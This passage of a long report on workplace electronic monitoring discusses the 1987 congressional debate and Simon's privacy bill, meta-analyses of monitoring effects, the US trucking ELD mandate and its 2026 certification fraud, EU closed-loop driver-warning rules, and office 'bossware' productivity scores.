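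Its reasons for caution were partly scientific. Monitored clerks often did monotonous work at a pace set by the machine, under the threat of losing their jobs, and no study had separated the effect of monitoring from the effects of these conditions. Hardly any court cases had shown where the law fell short. Employers might also restrain themselves if monitoring drove workers away, and automation might soon eliminate the most heavily monitored jobs. However, fewer than 20 percent of office workers belonged to a union, so most had nobody to bargain for them, and employers who could easily replace their clerks had little reason to fear losing them.

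The strongest argument against delay was that legal protection would shrink as workers got used to monitoring, because courts protected privacy at work according to what an employee could reasonably expect. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that the total change in working conditions might be great even though it was "gradual and hence imperceptible". Koops defined function creep in similar terms 34 years later.

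### The Privacy for Consumers and Workers Act

Simon's bill, S. 516, was an attempt at the third option. It would have done more than require notice, although Simon described it to the U.S. Senate hearing as "simply a notification bill". Employers would have had to give written notice of their monitoring systems, and a visible or audible signal when a supervisor was listening to a call. Employees could have seen the data about themselves. The bill would also have required personal data to be relevant to job performance, restricted its disclosure to others, and barred employers from using computer data as the only basis for an evaluation or a production quota.

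Cindia Cameron of 9to5 illustrated the rules with stories from people who had contacted the organisation. Sandra worked for an express mail company that tracked her trips to the toilet, and her supervisor told her that four a day was excessive and to see a doctor. The relevance rule was meant for cases like hers. The disclosure rule addressed employers' posting of individual results in the workplace, which 23 percent of respondents reported in a Massachusetts survey of 700 employees. Sylvia, a data-entry operator, had to make at least 11,000 keystrokes an hour and was paid only while logged on. If she left her machine running during a ten-minute break, she would have to make 13,200 keystrokes an hour for the other fifty minutes to keep up her average.

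Two of the accounts involved call records. Morton Bahr, president of the Communications Workers of America, said that a newspaper had kept a secret record of every call to its employees' union and the extension it came from. Unions had feared this in 1985, and both the notice rule and the relevance rule would have made it harder. In the other account, a recruiter named Kevin often phoned his wife to consult her about work because she worked for the same company. His supervisor used the daily printout to question him about the calls until he resigned. The bill might not have helped him much, because a record of a recruiter's calls is relevant to his job and Kevin knew about it.

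Supporters of the bill chose these stories, and the employers were mostly unnamed and did not get to answer them. Still, the stories were specific complaints about practices that an employer could have confirmed or denied.

The Office of Technology Assessment had recorded that employers mainly defended listening to calls as a way to check that customers received polite service and correct information. Employers could also be liable for an employee's mistakes. Speakers for security companies, manufacturers and airlines testified at the hearing, and Simon thought that amendments could resolve most of the security companies' concerns. In reply to the claim that listening had to be secret, Bahr said that West Virginia had banned secret telephone monitoring about ten years earlier, and that its telephone company afterwards ranked first in the Bell System in six of twelve categories of customer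 satisfaction. His example shows that good service was possible without secret monitoring, but it doesn't show that the ban improved service.

The case for unannounced listening has some merit, because an agent who hears a tone will behave better than usual on that call. That reasoning doesn't apply to call accounting, which records every call whether or not the employee knows about it. The financial firm's experience suggests that telling employees about the system makes it more effective. According to Cameron, employers also argued that they and their workers should settle any abuses between themselves. She answered that this was unrealistic for people without a union, and most monitored workers had none.

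S. 516 did not become law, although a companion bill in the House had more than 100 sponsors. Employers' opposition is the most likely reason. The bill would have imposed duties on organised industries to benefit clerical workers, most of whom were not organised, and bills of that kind often fail. This is an inference from who supported and opposed the bill, and it doesn't explain where or how the bill lost support.

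### Waiting for evidence

*35 Years Under Electronic Monitoring and Still Waiting for Worker Rights*, from the UC Berkeley Labor Center, criticises the Office of Technology Assessment's 1987 study for recognising that employers might abuse the technology but recommending that Congress "wait and see" for lack of data. It argues that decades of later research have found that electronic monitoring increases stress and causes other harms. The paper describes the 1987 advice a little unfairly. The study said that some factors favoured waiting and others favoured action, but it did not choose between them, and Congress then waited.

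Waiting to regulate was defensible on the question of stress, because a rule that mistook the cause might have banned keystroke counts and left the pace of work unchanged. Some employers were also changing their methods voluntarily. Simon cited a newspaper report that Bell Canada had stopped measuring the average call time of individual operators, except new ones, and had lost no efficiency by averaging whole offices instead. Renee Maurel, a reservation agent at Northwest Airlines, told the U.S. Senate hearing that the company now informed her in writing on days when it taped her calls, and used the tapes to coach her without grading her.

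However, Maurel had been under some form of monitoring for 27 years, and the improvement came only after new owners bought the airline, and they could reverse it. By then there was also more evidence on stress than in 1987. Bahr's union had worked with the University of Wisconsin on a study in which monitored telephone workers reported more fatigue and tension than unmonitored ones.

The case for waiting was weakest for telephone records, because the argument for restricting their use did not depend on medical research. Secretly checking whether an employee has spoken to journalists is objectionable even if it causes no measurable stress, and by 1987 Congress knew of reports that this had happened. A narrow law could have kept call records away from supervisors and required employers to state what the records were for.

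## Experiments on electronic monitoring

In 1987 the Office of Technology Assessment could not tell how much of clerks' stress came from monitoring and how much from the rest of the job. In a laboratory, researchers can keep the job the same and change only the monitoring. John Aiello and Kathryn Kolb published such an experiment in 1995. Their participants typed data into a computer, either alone, alongside others without interacting, or as members of a close-knit group. Aiello and Kolb monitored some participants individually and others only as a group, and left the rest unmonitored.

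Among skilled participants, those who were monitored typed more entries than those who were not, while the reverse was true of less skilled participants. The unmonitored participants and the members of close-knit groups felt the least stress. People sometimes slack off when only a group's total counts, but Aiello and Kolb found no sign of this among the participants they monitored as a group. This may be their most useful result for anyone who wants to limit monitoring, because it suggests that an employer can keep output up without measuring each person's work. It fits Bell Canada's report that it lost no efficiency by averaging results across whole offices. However, the experiment used a laboratory task, and nobody's job depended on it.

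Psychologists call the difference between skilled and unskilled participants social facilitation. Robert Zajonc argued in 1965 that the presence of other people makes us more likely to do whatever comes most readily, which is usually hitting the right key for a good typist but often the wrong one for a beginner. Rubenstein (2016), in *Computer Monitoring in the Workplace*, describes a later experiment in which two observers sat in the room, sometimes blindfolded. People did better on well-practised tasks only when the observers could see. People therefore seem to react more to the prospect of being judged than to the presence of others. If so, a manager who starts judging people by an existing log could change how they work, even if the log stays the same.

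The effect is not entirely reliable. Rubenstein gave 180 students easy and hard arithmetic problems. Some worked unobserved, some had a supervisor sitting behind them, and some knew the supervisor was following their screen from another computer. The expected pattern did not appear, but the students who had experienced computer monitoring viewed it more favourably than the others, which is consistent with Riso's finding that employees grow accustomed to it.

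### Average effects

A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) pooled 73 samples with 17,512 people. It was an early version of *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (2023). *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) pooled 70 samples, probably from many of the same studies.

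Both teams report correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. The ranges in brackets are 95 percent confidence intervals, which show how uncertain each average is.

| Outcome | Ravid and colleagues | Siegel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | 0.05 (−0.01 to 0.12) | −0.01 (−0.06 to 0.03) |
| Stress | 0.19 (0.15 to 0.23) | 0.11 (0.05 to 0.17) |
| Job satisfaction | −0.02 (−0.12 to 0.08) | −0.10 (−0.16 to −0.04) |
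| Rule-breaking | no estimate | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.16) |

These correlations are small. Suppose that half the workers in an office are monitored and that stress follows a bell curve. With a correlation of 0.11 between monitoring and stress, about 54% of monitored workers would be more stressed than the office's median worker, compared with about 46% of unmonitored workers. With a correlation of 0.19, the figures would be about 58% and 42%. With a correlation of −0.10 between monitoring and job satisfaction, about 46% of monitored workers would be more satisfied than the median worker, compared with about 54% of unmonitored workers.

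The performance result is more damaging to the case for monitoring, since performance is the main reason employers give for it. Siegel and colleagues had predicted an improvement but found none. Ravid and colleagues did find a small positive correlation (0.11) when they looked only at how well people did their core tasks.

Monitoring has an average effect on performance of about zero, but it seems to help in some settings and hurt in others. Ravid and colleagues estimate that 80 percent of the true effects on performance lie between −0.18 and 0.28. Aiello and Kolb's experiment shows one way the average could be near zero, because gains among skilled workers and losses among unskilled ones would partly cancel out. The effects on stress vary much less.

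Whether monitoring causes the stress is less clear. Siegel and colleagues found a correlation of 0.16 between monitoring and stress in workplace studies but 0.00 in laboratory studies. Most of the workplace studies were not experiments. One early survey compared 50 monitored clerks from two organisations with 94 unmonitored clerks from three others. The monitored clerks reported more stress, but the organisations may have differed in many other ways. Laboratory tasks, however, may be too brief and trivial to upset anyone, such as one in which students put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes.

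The UC Berkeley Labor Center is probably right that monitoring increases stress, since workplace studies consistently link the two, but the experiments alone would not establish this.

### Purpose and use

Whether monitoring works probably depends on the kind of monitoring. Ravid and colleagues classify monitoring by its purpose, invasiveness, timing and transparency, using a scheme from their own earlier review. Timing covers whether the system collects data continuously and how quickly workers receive feedback. Transparency is how much workers know about the monitoring.

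In this scheme, purpose means the employer's stated purpose, and it has four categories. The first is judging performance and preventing losses, the second is training, and the third is keeping administrative records and protecting safety. The fourth, which Ravid and colleagues call surveillance, is monitoring for which the employer gives no reason.

Monitoring for safety or administration correlated with task performance at 0.19, and monitoring to judge performance at 0.08. When no reason was stated, the correlation was −0.05, which is indistinguishable from no effect. Ravid and colleagues conclude that employers should communicate a clear purpose, but the confidence intervals overlap, and Siegel and colleagues found no convincing difference between purposes. In their data, performance was slightly better when workers received no explanation. These findings therefore don't prove that stating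 a purpose improves output.

There is somewhat better evidence that what employers do with the data matters. Siegel and colleagues found that monitoring had a correlation of −0.25 with job satisfaction when it came with performance targets, compared with −0.08 when it did not. These estimates are imprecise enough that the difference could be due to chance. The difference is clearer for feedback. Monitoring had a correlation of 0.27 with stress in studies where the system gave people feedback and −0.02 in studies where it gave none, and the confidence intervals did not overlap. The studies also differed in other ways, so feedback may not explain the whole gap, but the results suggest that much of the stress comes from what happens after the data is recorded.

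Siegel and colleagues describe a field experiment in which airline captains cut their fuel consumption, especially when they had a target to meet. Across all the studies, though, monitoring was no better for performance with targets than without them.

Rubenstein reports that a 2007 study by Wells, Moorman and Werner found that employees considered monitoring fairer if they believed it was meant to build their skills, and less fair if they believed it was meant to catch poor work, which they took as a sign of distrust. Physicians might therefore well accept the kind of monitoring Li and colleagues suggest, in which hospitals would use software logs to find those who need training. Whether this would spare them stress is unknown, because Ravid and colleagues found no study of developmental monitoring that measured stress. Training also requires feedback, which was associated with more stress.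 The tone of the feedback may matter. Rubenstein cites an experiment by Alder and Ambrose in which specific, considerate feedback made monitoring seem fairer than vague, insensitive feedback did, whether a person or a computer delivered it.

### Relevance, control and openness

Later research gives some support to the relevance rule in Senator Simon's bill. Rubenstein reports that in work Bradley Alge published in 2001, people judged monitoring fairer when the information collected was relevant to decisions about their work. Relevant monitoring felt less like an invasion of privacy, and this explained the whole link between relevance and perceived fairness.

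However, requiring data to be relevant is not enough, as the recruiter Kevin's case showed, because this limits what an employer collects more than how the employer later uses it.

Alge also found that monitoring seemed fairer when workers had a say in it. Ravid and colleagues report a similar result for target control, their term for the worker's control over how and when monitoring takes place. More control correlated at 0.26 with perceived fairness and −0.15 with the feeling that monitoring invaded privacy. Control made no detectable difference to job satisfaction in the three samples that measured it. Van Alstyne's agreement with the molders and blacksmiths went further by also letting them challenge the results.

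Control is one part of what Ravid and colleagues call invasiveness. Another is breadth, the number of ways in which an employer monitors someone. In three samples, broader monitoring was associated with a weaker sense of autonomy (a correlation of −0.24). The evidence on breadth was weaker for other outcomes. When Ravid and colleagues combined the parts of invasiveness, more invasive monitoring was associated with worse performance (−0.22), but this result rests on only six samples and the true figure could be close to zero. An employer who adds screenshots to keystroke counts therefore has little reason to expect better work. Parkes (2023) points out in *Watching me, watching you* that software makes such additions easy, because a package bought for one kind of monitoring often contains several others.

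Openness about monitoring has the most consistent results. People who knew more about the monitoring were more satisfied, more committed to their employer and more likely to think their employer treated them fairly. The correlations were 0.38 for satisfaction and 0.22 for fairness, both large compared with most in this research. But only two studies measured stress, too few for Ravid and colleagues to say whether openness reduces it.

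Scope creep depends most on the part of invasiveness that Ravid and colleagues call constraints, which are the limits an organisation sets on when it collects data, who can see the data and how it may use them. They give no separate estimate of the effect of constraints. The research therefore offers reasonable evidence that workers prefer relevant, open monitoring that they can influence, but very little on whether restricting access to the data or their use helps workers.

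Most of these studies also measure how people feel about a limit, not whether the employer kept to it. A company could score high on fairness by promising that only the IT department would see the logs, then secretly show them to managers.

### Rule-breaking, theft and safety

Siegel and colleagues found slightly more rule-breaking among monitored workers, with a correlation of 0.09 across 11 samples. Employers may argue that monitoring is justified, however workers feel about it, if it prevents theft or saves lives, but this average does not suggest that it reduces rule-breaking. One explanation is that workers take monitoring as a sign of distrust and feel entitled to retaliate. Chase Thiel and colleagues, whose work is included in the average, argue instead that monitored people feel less responsible for their own conduct and rely on the system to police it. In one of their experiments,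 people who knew they were being monitored cheated more than people who were not monitored.

This doesn't refute the claim about theft. The averaged studies relied on workers' reports about themselves or their colleagues, and they covered a wide range of misconduct, including personal internet use at work. Employers may also monitor more closely where misconduct is already a problem. A camera over a till could stop workers from stealing cash even if they responded by taking longer breaks, and an average across all misconduct would not show the drop in theft.

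Some field evidence is more favourable to monitoring. Bhave's *The Invisible Eye?* found that shorter gaps between assessments in call centres were associated with better call quality. The Association for Psychological Science's *Can Electronic Monitoring Improve Employee Performance?* reports that more frequent monitoring did not reduce web surfing or personal calls, but was associated with more helping of co-workers. Employees may have been trying to make a good impression before their evaluations, though their colleagues would still have benefited.

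The best pooled evidence on safety comes from Ravid and colleagues, who found a correlation of 0.19 between safety or administrative monitoring and task performance (ten samples, 1,848 people, confidence interval 0.03 to 0.36). This category includes police body cameras, but also video that a company records only to learn how people do a job. The correlation therefore shows that such monitoring can accompany better work, not that it prevents injuries. Siegel and colleagues excluded studies of electronic hand-washing monitoring in hospitals, which might have helped the employers' case, because hand-washing is a single, well-defined action and most jobs are not. A more direct test of safety would compare accidents before and after monitoring began, which became possible for American trucks when the government made electronic logs compulsory.

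Monitoring probably improves safety in some jobs, but that would justify collecting and using data only as safety requires. Siegel and colleagues mention a location device that an employer could use to follow workers throughout the day, or only to find them after an accident.

### Changing the purpose after collection

Both meta-analyses compare people who heard one explanation with others who heard a different one or none. These comparisons can show whether workers prefer one use of data to another, but not what happens when an employer promises one use and later changes it. Neither meta-analysis reports an experiment in which researchers collected data for one purpose and then used them for another, so the effect of scope creep seems to be largely untested.

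A field experiment published in 2025 came fairly close to testing scope creep, because it gave existing data to new readers. A service organisation had been producing daily figures on how its front-line employees spent their time, which only supervisors could see. It then let some of the employees see their own figures. Their nonproductive time fell by 11 percent relative to a control group, but they spent the saved time largely on whatever else was most convenient, and not strictly on work that earned revenue. This was a mild form of scope creep, since the new readers were the people the data described. Giving the same figures to a disciplinary panel might have had quite different effects.

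Evidence on AI monitors is even thinner. Half of the studies that Siegel and colleagues pooled date from 2009 or earlier. In 2026 Burger King announced Patty, an AI chatbot in employees' headsets. *Your boss is watching you* (KESQ, 2026) describes Patty as tracking whether cashiers forget to say please and thank you. The chatbot also warns them when a soda fountain is running low. An average based mostly on older systems doesn't show how cashiers will react to one that both monitors their manners and alerts them to low supplies.

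Researchers could test the effect of changing what data is used for with three groups of clerks doing the same work. They would tell the first group that its typing speeds were for planning, and use them only for that. They would tell the second group at the start that the speeds would also affect its pay. They would tell the third group only about planning, but after a month the employer would start using the speeds already recorded to set that group's pay. Comparing the second and third groups would help separate the harm caused by the change from the harm caused by basing pay on typing speed.

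Such an experiment would be hard to run because the researchers would have to surprise people about their pay. Few ethics boards would like that, although compensation might make it acceptable. A more basic problem is that clerks who expected a pay cut, as Roy's workmates did, would type slowly from the first day whatever the researchers promised, so all three groups might look alike.

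## Driver data in trucks and cars

American truck drivers may drive for at most 11 hours in a 14-hour working day, and must then take 10 hours off. Drivers who kept paper logs could hide extra hours by writing down a later start time. Since December 18, 2017, the federal government has required nearly all long-haul trucks to carry an electronic logging device, which automatically records when the truck is being driven. The stated purpose was to make drivers obey the limits and so reduce crashes caused by fatigue.

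### What the device records

According to the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA, 2016), which regulates trucking companies, a truck's electronic logging device records the date, time, location, engine hours, miles driven, and the identity of the driver, truck and trucking company. The Code of Federal Regulations (2018) requires the device to record this data at least once an hour while the truck is moving. The device also makes an entry when the driver changes duty status, for example from driving to resting.

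The device shows the driver how much time is left but doesn't stop the truck when the hours run out. A roadside inspector can read the log and order a driver who has exceeded the limit to rest.

The rules include some data minimisation. When a carrier allows a driver to use the truck for a personal trip, the device leaves the miles and engine hours blank and records the location only to within about ten miles. An inspector can see that the driver was off duty but not the address where the truck was parked.

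But a carrier can use even this short record to measure productivity. It can compare a driver who covers 620 miles in a shift with another who covers 540 on the same route. Two hourly entries 78 miles apart also show that a driver was speeding on a road with a limit of 65.

### A limit on the government

Congress ordered the mandate in 2012 and limited the use of the data in the same section of the law, *Electronic logging devices and brake maintenance regulations* (49 U.S.C. 31137). Subsection (e) allows the Secretary of Transportation to use the data only to enforce motor carrier safety and related regulations. It sets a tighter limit for enforcement personnel, requiring the Secretary to take measures so that they use the data "only for the purpose of determining compliance with hours of service requirements". This seems to bar an inspector who notices the 78-mile hour from using it as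 evidence of speeding, even though speeding is a safety matter.

In September 2016, a federal appeals judge raised the possibility that enforcement would drift beyond this limit. The judge was hearing a lawsuit by the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents drivers who run their own trucks. According to Overdrive's *Will enforcement use ELD data for purposes beyond hours of service?*, the government's lawyer answered that an official policy from December 2015 restricted use of the data to hours of service, and that the policy also covered state officers enforcing the federal rules. The trade magazine filed a freedom of information request for a copy of the policy. The court upheld the ELD mandate that October.

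Subsection (e) does not restrict carriers, insurers or software companies. The version of the section that Congress replaced in 2012 prohibited harassment but added that the devices "may be used to monitor productivity of the operators". Congress deleted that permission but did not ban the practice, so carriers remained free to monitor productivity.

The ban on harassment survived, and according to FMCSA's *General FAQ’s* (2017), it covers data from connected technology, such as a fleet management system, as well as from the log itself. Drivers who believe a carrier has harassed them can seek redress. But the regulation defines harassment narrowly, as using the data in a way that the carrier knew, or should have known, would lead the driver to break the hours limits or to drive while ill or exhausted. A dispatcher who sees that a driver has stopped to sleep and orders the truck back onto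 the road may be guilty of harassment, but a manager who withholds a bonus from everyone with below-average mileage probably isn't.

Carriers must also keep the logs for at least six months so that investigators can examine them. The regulation sets no deadline for deleting them.

### From the log to fleet management

Karen Levy, who teaches information science at Cornell University, spent about twelve years studying how monitoring changed truckers' work. She says in *Labor Under Many Eyes* that the mandate gave employers and other companies a foundation for much wider surveillance. She compares it to a law requiring every worker to carry a phone that can make calls. Almost everyone would get a smartphone, because that is what shops sell, and so would also carry a camera and a location tracker.

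Many carriers bought the electronic log as one module of a fleet management system. These systems can report a truck's speed, fuel use and departures from the planned route while the driver is still on the road. Some include cameras that monitor drivers for drooping eyelids. The systems can collect far more data than the law requires. One that reports a truck's position every ten seconds would collect 3,960 positions over 11 hours of driving, while recording it hourly, as the law requires, would produce about a dozen.

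The government wants drivers to obey the hours limits, the carrier wants cheaper deliveries and an insurer wants to predict claims, but one installation can supply data for all three. Levy calls this "surveillance interoperability". Companies that sell services to truckers, such as overnight parking reservations, also want the data. Large carriers supported the mandate partly because they could afford it more easily than small competitors and had more to gain from analysing a whole fleet.

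The smartphone comparison is somewhat overstated, because basic devices exist. FMCSA's *ELD Oversight Report* (2023) describes some with minimal functions that a carrier can buy without a subscription, and others that cost a few dollars a month. In 2015 the agency estimated the annual cost at $166 for a device that transfers its data locally and $419 for one that sends it over a mobile network. But the carrier usually chooses the device, and a driver who would prefer a basic one has little say. Levy also reports that regulators expected many firms to buy the fuller systems and based some of their estimates of costs and benefits on them.

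The drivers Levy interviewed objected to more than the loss of privacy. In Truckers News' *New book considers the impact of electronic logging devices on drivers*, Levy says they took the devices as a sign that nobody trusted them to tell the truth or judge when to rest. Many thought the industry's real problems were low pay and detention time, the hours spent waiting for a truck to be loaded or unloaded. In an industry survey that Levy cites, 78 percent of drivers felt more pressure after the mandate to drive when they thought it better to stop. The sample was not representative, so the exact figure means little, but the complaint makes sense because time spent waiting or napping usually counts against the 14-hour limit on the working day.

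### The carriers' case

Carriers can get some value from equipment they had to buy by analysing the logs. The MIT study *Utilization of the American Truck Driver* (2020) applied machine learning to six months of raw logs to find ways for managers to "control and improve driver utilization", meaning the share of a driver's available time spent on productive work. It acknowledged that the mandate was meant to reduce fatigue and accidents. Using the logs this way is plainly secondary use, but it could also benefit drivers. A carrier that can prove its driver waited four hours at a warehouse is in a better position to charge the warehouse for the delay.

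Carriers also have a safety argument for collecting more than drivers' hours. A driver who is well within the hours limit can still be tired, looking at a phone or driving too fast. A camera can detect a driver falling asleep in the third hour of a shift, which an hours log can't show. Seeing Machines, which sells driver-monitoring cameras, advertises a service with human intervention that it says cuts fatigue-related driving events by more than 90 percent, though this is the company's own figure and counts events rather than crashes.

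The American Trucking Associations, which represents large carriers, has urged the Department of Transportation to keep the mandate because it improves compliance with the hours limits. FreightWaves' *Trucking groups clash over logging driver work hours* reports that the owner-operators' association replied that the costs outweigh the benefits. The two groups are mostly arguing about different outcomes, since drivers can obey the hours limits without having fewer crashes.

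### Crashes after the mandate

*Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021) measured how violations and crashes changed under the electronic logging device mandate, using data from four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes between January 2017 and September 2018. It compared small carriers with eight large carriers that the mandate hardly affected because they had installed the devices years earlier. If violations or crashes changed more among the small carriers, the mandate was a likely reason.

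Compliance improved a great deal. University of Arkansas' *New Research Questions Benefits of Federally Mandated Truck Monitoring Devices* reports that carriers with a single truck had 43 percent fewer hours violations after the mandate. Scott and colleagues' own article in MH&L, *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, reports that the worst violations became about 36 percent less frequent at first, and more than 50 percent once strict enforcement began in April 2018.

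Over the same period, violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding and following too closely, rose by 26 percent among single-truck carriers. Crashes rose by 11.6 percent for independent owner-operators and 9 percent for carriers with two to twenty trucks, according to the University of Arkansas' *Trucking Accidents Up After Electronic Logging Device Mandate, Study Finds*. The government had predicted in 2015 that the mandate would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year.

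Scott and colleagues explain this as offense displacement, criminology's term for what happens when closer policing of one offense leads people to commit another. Most long-haul drivers are paid by the mile. Suppose a driver has 600 miles to cover. On a normal day, the driver could take the full 11 hours and average 55 miles an hour. After a five-hour wait at a loading dock, only nine hours of the working day remain, and the driver has to average 67. A driver with a paper log could have hidden the wait and driven at the usual speed, but one with an electronic log has to either speed or lose money.

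The evidence for the shift in violations is stronger than the evidence on crashes. The control group consisted of a few very large companies, and a one-truck business may react differently to a busy freight market like that of 2018. The data also covered only five months of strict enforcement. The University of Arkansas' summary therefore concludes only that crashes among small carriers did not decrease and may have increased. Still, if the devices had produced the predicted improvement on a large scale, it should have been visible in the data, and it was not. Levy adds that deaths in truck crashes later reached a thirty-year high, but without a control group that figure can't show what the devices contributed.

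These results can support opposite conclusions about scope creep. If drivers speed because the device checks only their hours, a carrier has a good reason to monitor speed as well. Scott and colleagues advise managers to look out for drivers who accumulate unsafe driving violations, which raise insurance premiums and put off customers. But monitoring speed would still leave the driver in the example with 600 miles to cover in nine hours. In FreightWaves' *Book by Cornell professor takes skeptical look at ELDs, surveillance*, Levy argues for addressing the causes of fatigue directly. Paying drivers properly for waiting would remove much of the reason to speed, and wouldn't require any data about how they drive.

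A speed limiter, which caps a truck's speed, also works without keeping a record of the driver. Two federal agencies proposed requiring limiters on heavy vehicles but later withdrew the proposal. The U.S. Department of Transportation explains that trucks forced to go slower than surrounding traffic became a hazard.

### Changes to the rules in 2025 and 2026

Recent changes mostly concern whether the logs are accurate. Manufacturers certify their own devices, and some have sold devices that help carriers cheat. Transport Topics' *FMCSA Toughens ELD Certification Process* reports that FMCSA announced a "complete overhaul" of its vetting in December 2025. On November 12, 2026, it removed 133 devices from its registered list, the most it had ever removed at once. It revoked 121, and the providers withdrew the other 12.

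Lockridge (2026) describes some of the alleged frauds in *FMCSA Removes 100-plus ELDs From its Certified Device List*. Carriers could call one provider's support line to have driving time erased and rest periods invented while the truck was moving. Other logs showed trucks travelling at up to 130 miles an hour because someone had shortened the driving time without shortening the distance. For example, a 390-mile trip that took six hours at 65 miles an hour would appear to have taken three.

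*How ATA Wants to Fix ELD Certification* (Lockridge, 2026) describes the American Trucking Associations' plan for independent certification of electronic logging devices (ELDs), fraud detection and closer oversight of providers. In Congress, the GHOSTRUCK Act would allow only people in North America to edit the logs and would still require drivers to approve each edit. FleetOwner's *GHOSTRUCK Act introduced to strengthen ELD record oversight* reports that both large carriers and owner-operators support the bill. A House highway bill would also change certification and would exempt some livestock haulers from the ELD mandate. In 2026, FMCSA stopped requiring drivers to carry the device's manual. The government has also confirmed that trucks built before 2000 remain exempt from the mandate.

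More accurate logs would make the hours limits easier to enforce. They would also be more useful to employers and insurers, and none of these measures addresses how those companies use them.

### Europe's closed loop

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) requires new cars, vans, trucks and buses to warn drowsy or distracted drivers. Fatigue is a factor in 10 to 25 percent of road crashes in the EU, according to the EU's rules for drowsiness warnings. The regulation treats the data very differently from the American mandate. Under Article 6(3), the warning systems may not continuously record or keep any data beyond what they need for their purpose within a "closed-loop system", which here means that the vehicle detects the driver's state and decides whether to give a warning without sending the data anywhere else. Third parties may never have access to the data, and the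 system must delete them immediately after processing.

A camera can detect that a driver is looking away from the road without storing video. Suppose it takes 30 pictures a second. For each picture, software estimates where the driver is looking. It adds one to a counter if the driver is looking away from the road and resets the counter to zero if not. Each new picture overwrites the last, so the system needs to hold only one picture and the current count. When the counter reaches 90, the driver has been looking away for three seconds and the car sounds a warning.

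Drowsiness warnings may not need a camera. The regulation defines them as assessing alertness "through vehicle systems analysis", which can mean detecting late, jerky steering corrections. The system has to store enough data from the journey to detect that the steering has worsened, and the rule permits this because the system could not work otherwise. The European Union's technical requirements also require the system to work without biometric information such as facial recognition. The European Union allows cameras for distraction warnings but forbids the system to identify the driver.

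Once driver data are deleted, an employer cannot use them to discipline a driver, an insurer cannot use them to set a premium, and the police cannot demand them after a crash. Deletion is a stronger protection than purpose limitation, which relies on whoever holds the data to obey the rule. Authorities can also check that a vehicle is designed to delete the data when they approve the model for sale, instead of inspecting how thousands of employers behave afterwards.

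Deleting the data immediately also has drawbacks. A driver wrongly accused of falling asleep cannot use the system to prove otherwise, and a carrier cannot find out which drivers keep getting warnings and may need a different schedule or a doctor. Engineers who want to know why a warning was false have to reproduce the situation in tests.

The same regulation requires a separate event data recorder for investigating crashes. It stores data such as speed and braking from shortly before, during and just after a collision, and the driver cannot switch it off. It must not store the last four digits of the vehicle identification number, which would single out one car, or anything else that could identify the vehicle or its owner. National authorities may receive the data only for accident research and analysis.

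An hours log has to include the driver's name and history, because an inspector needs to know how long a particular driver has worked over the past several days. American regulators could still have separated the log from other systems. Levy suggests a "governance seam", a term from the legal scholars Paul Ohm and Brett Frischmann for a design that deliberately makes it hard for data to pass from one system to another. Such a separation would have kept the eyelid camera and the ten-second positions apart from the mandatory device, but regulators discussed it and did not adopt it. Even with this separation, carriers could have compared drivers by their mileage.

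### Cameras outside the loop

Drowsiness warnings became compulsory for new vehicle types in July 2022 and for all new vehicles in July 2024. Distraction warnings became compulsory for new types in July 2024 and for all new vehicles in July 2026. Many vehicles on European roads predate these requirements, and it is too early to know whether the limit will survive pressure from fleets and insurers that want the data.

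Tesla used clips from cameras in customers' cars to train its driver-assistance software, and employed people to label the footage. In April 2023 Reuters reported, based on interviews with former employees, that groups of workers had shared customers' recordings on an internal messaging system between 2019 and 2022. The clips included crashes, road rage and a naked man approaching a car. Tesla had assured customers in its privacy notice that the recordings stayed anonymous, but several former employees said the software they used could show where a clip came from, which might reveal where the owner lived.

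These cameras mostly faced outwards, and the workers seem to have shared the clips for amusement, not on the company's instructions. Sharing them was still a new use of the recordings, by people who had access to them for a legitimate job. A stricter privacy notice would not have stopped the workers, whereas a closed loop would have left them no clips to share. With a closed loop, though, Tesla would have had to train its software on other recordings.

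Article 6(3) of the European rule restricts only the compulsory warning systems, so a fleet can also install a separate camera, which comes under general data protection law instead. Seeing Machines markets extra services to fleet operators under the heading "Beyond GSR compliance" (GSR is the industry's name for the 2019 regulation). These include human intervention, which presumably requires someone outside the truck to learn that the driver is tired. This may well prevent crashes, and a carrier could reasonably want it, but data then leaves the closed loop, and the driver has to rely on the carrier's promises about who sees the footage and for how long.

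## Office monitoring software and records of AI use

Office workers, like drivers with fleet cameras, depend on promises about who will see their data. Office monitoring software, which critics call "bossware", spread during the coronavirus pandemic, when many managers could no longer see their staff. More than two-thirds of American workers are now under some form of electronic monitoring, according to LPE Project's *Your Boss is Probably Spying on You*.

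Office monitoring software typically records when someone is using the keyboard or mouse and which applications and websites are open. It may also take screenshots, track a phone's location and scan messages. Some of this monitoring began as a security measure. *Workplace Surveillance and Insider Threat Risk Management* (2026) describes email monitoring as a defence against harassment and phishing, and says that during the pandemic employers also used keyloggers, which record each keystroke, to catch careless mistakes that could do damage.

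### From activity to a score

Products calculate their scores differently, but a simple one is the share of seconds in which the worker uses the mouse or keyboard. A ten-minute block has 600 seconds, so someone who types or clicks in 510 of them scores 85 percent. Someone who stops for four minutes to read a contract can score at most 60 percent.

Software can also score workers by the applications they use. The employer judges whether each program or website is productive, much as an observer judges a worker's pace in a time study, and the software adds up the time. A designer who spends two hours of an eight-hour day looking for ideas on a site labelled unproductive would score 75 percent, even if those were the most useful hours of the day.

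The vendor Hubstaff says it measures how much people use the mouse and keyboard, but never records which keys they press and doesn't read their email. In *Common Hubstaff Misconceptions*, on the company's website, Mukherjee adds that screenshots are off by default and that managers can use the data to spot overwork. Not recording which keys people press is real data minimisation, since a count of keystrokes can't reveal a password. The screenshot default is a weaker limit because the employer can change it.

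### How workers learn what the software does

Sum, Shi and Fox (2024), in *It's Always a Losing Game*, interviewed ten people who had worked under monitoring and analysed 200 Reddit posts. One interviewee was an engineer in India who trained AI chatbots as a second job. His manager told him that Hubstaff would only track the websites he visited and take a screenshot every ten minutes. He then learned from YouTube videos that it could also record his mouse movements, keyboard activity, idle time and applications. He learned from colleagues whom the company had disciplined that he had to stay at 85 percent productivity or risk losing his place on the project. He was still unsure how the software calculated the figure.

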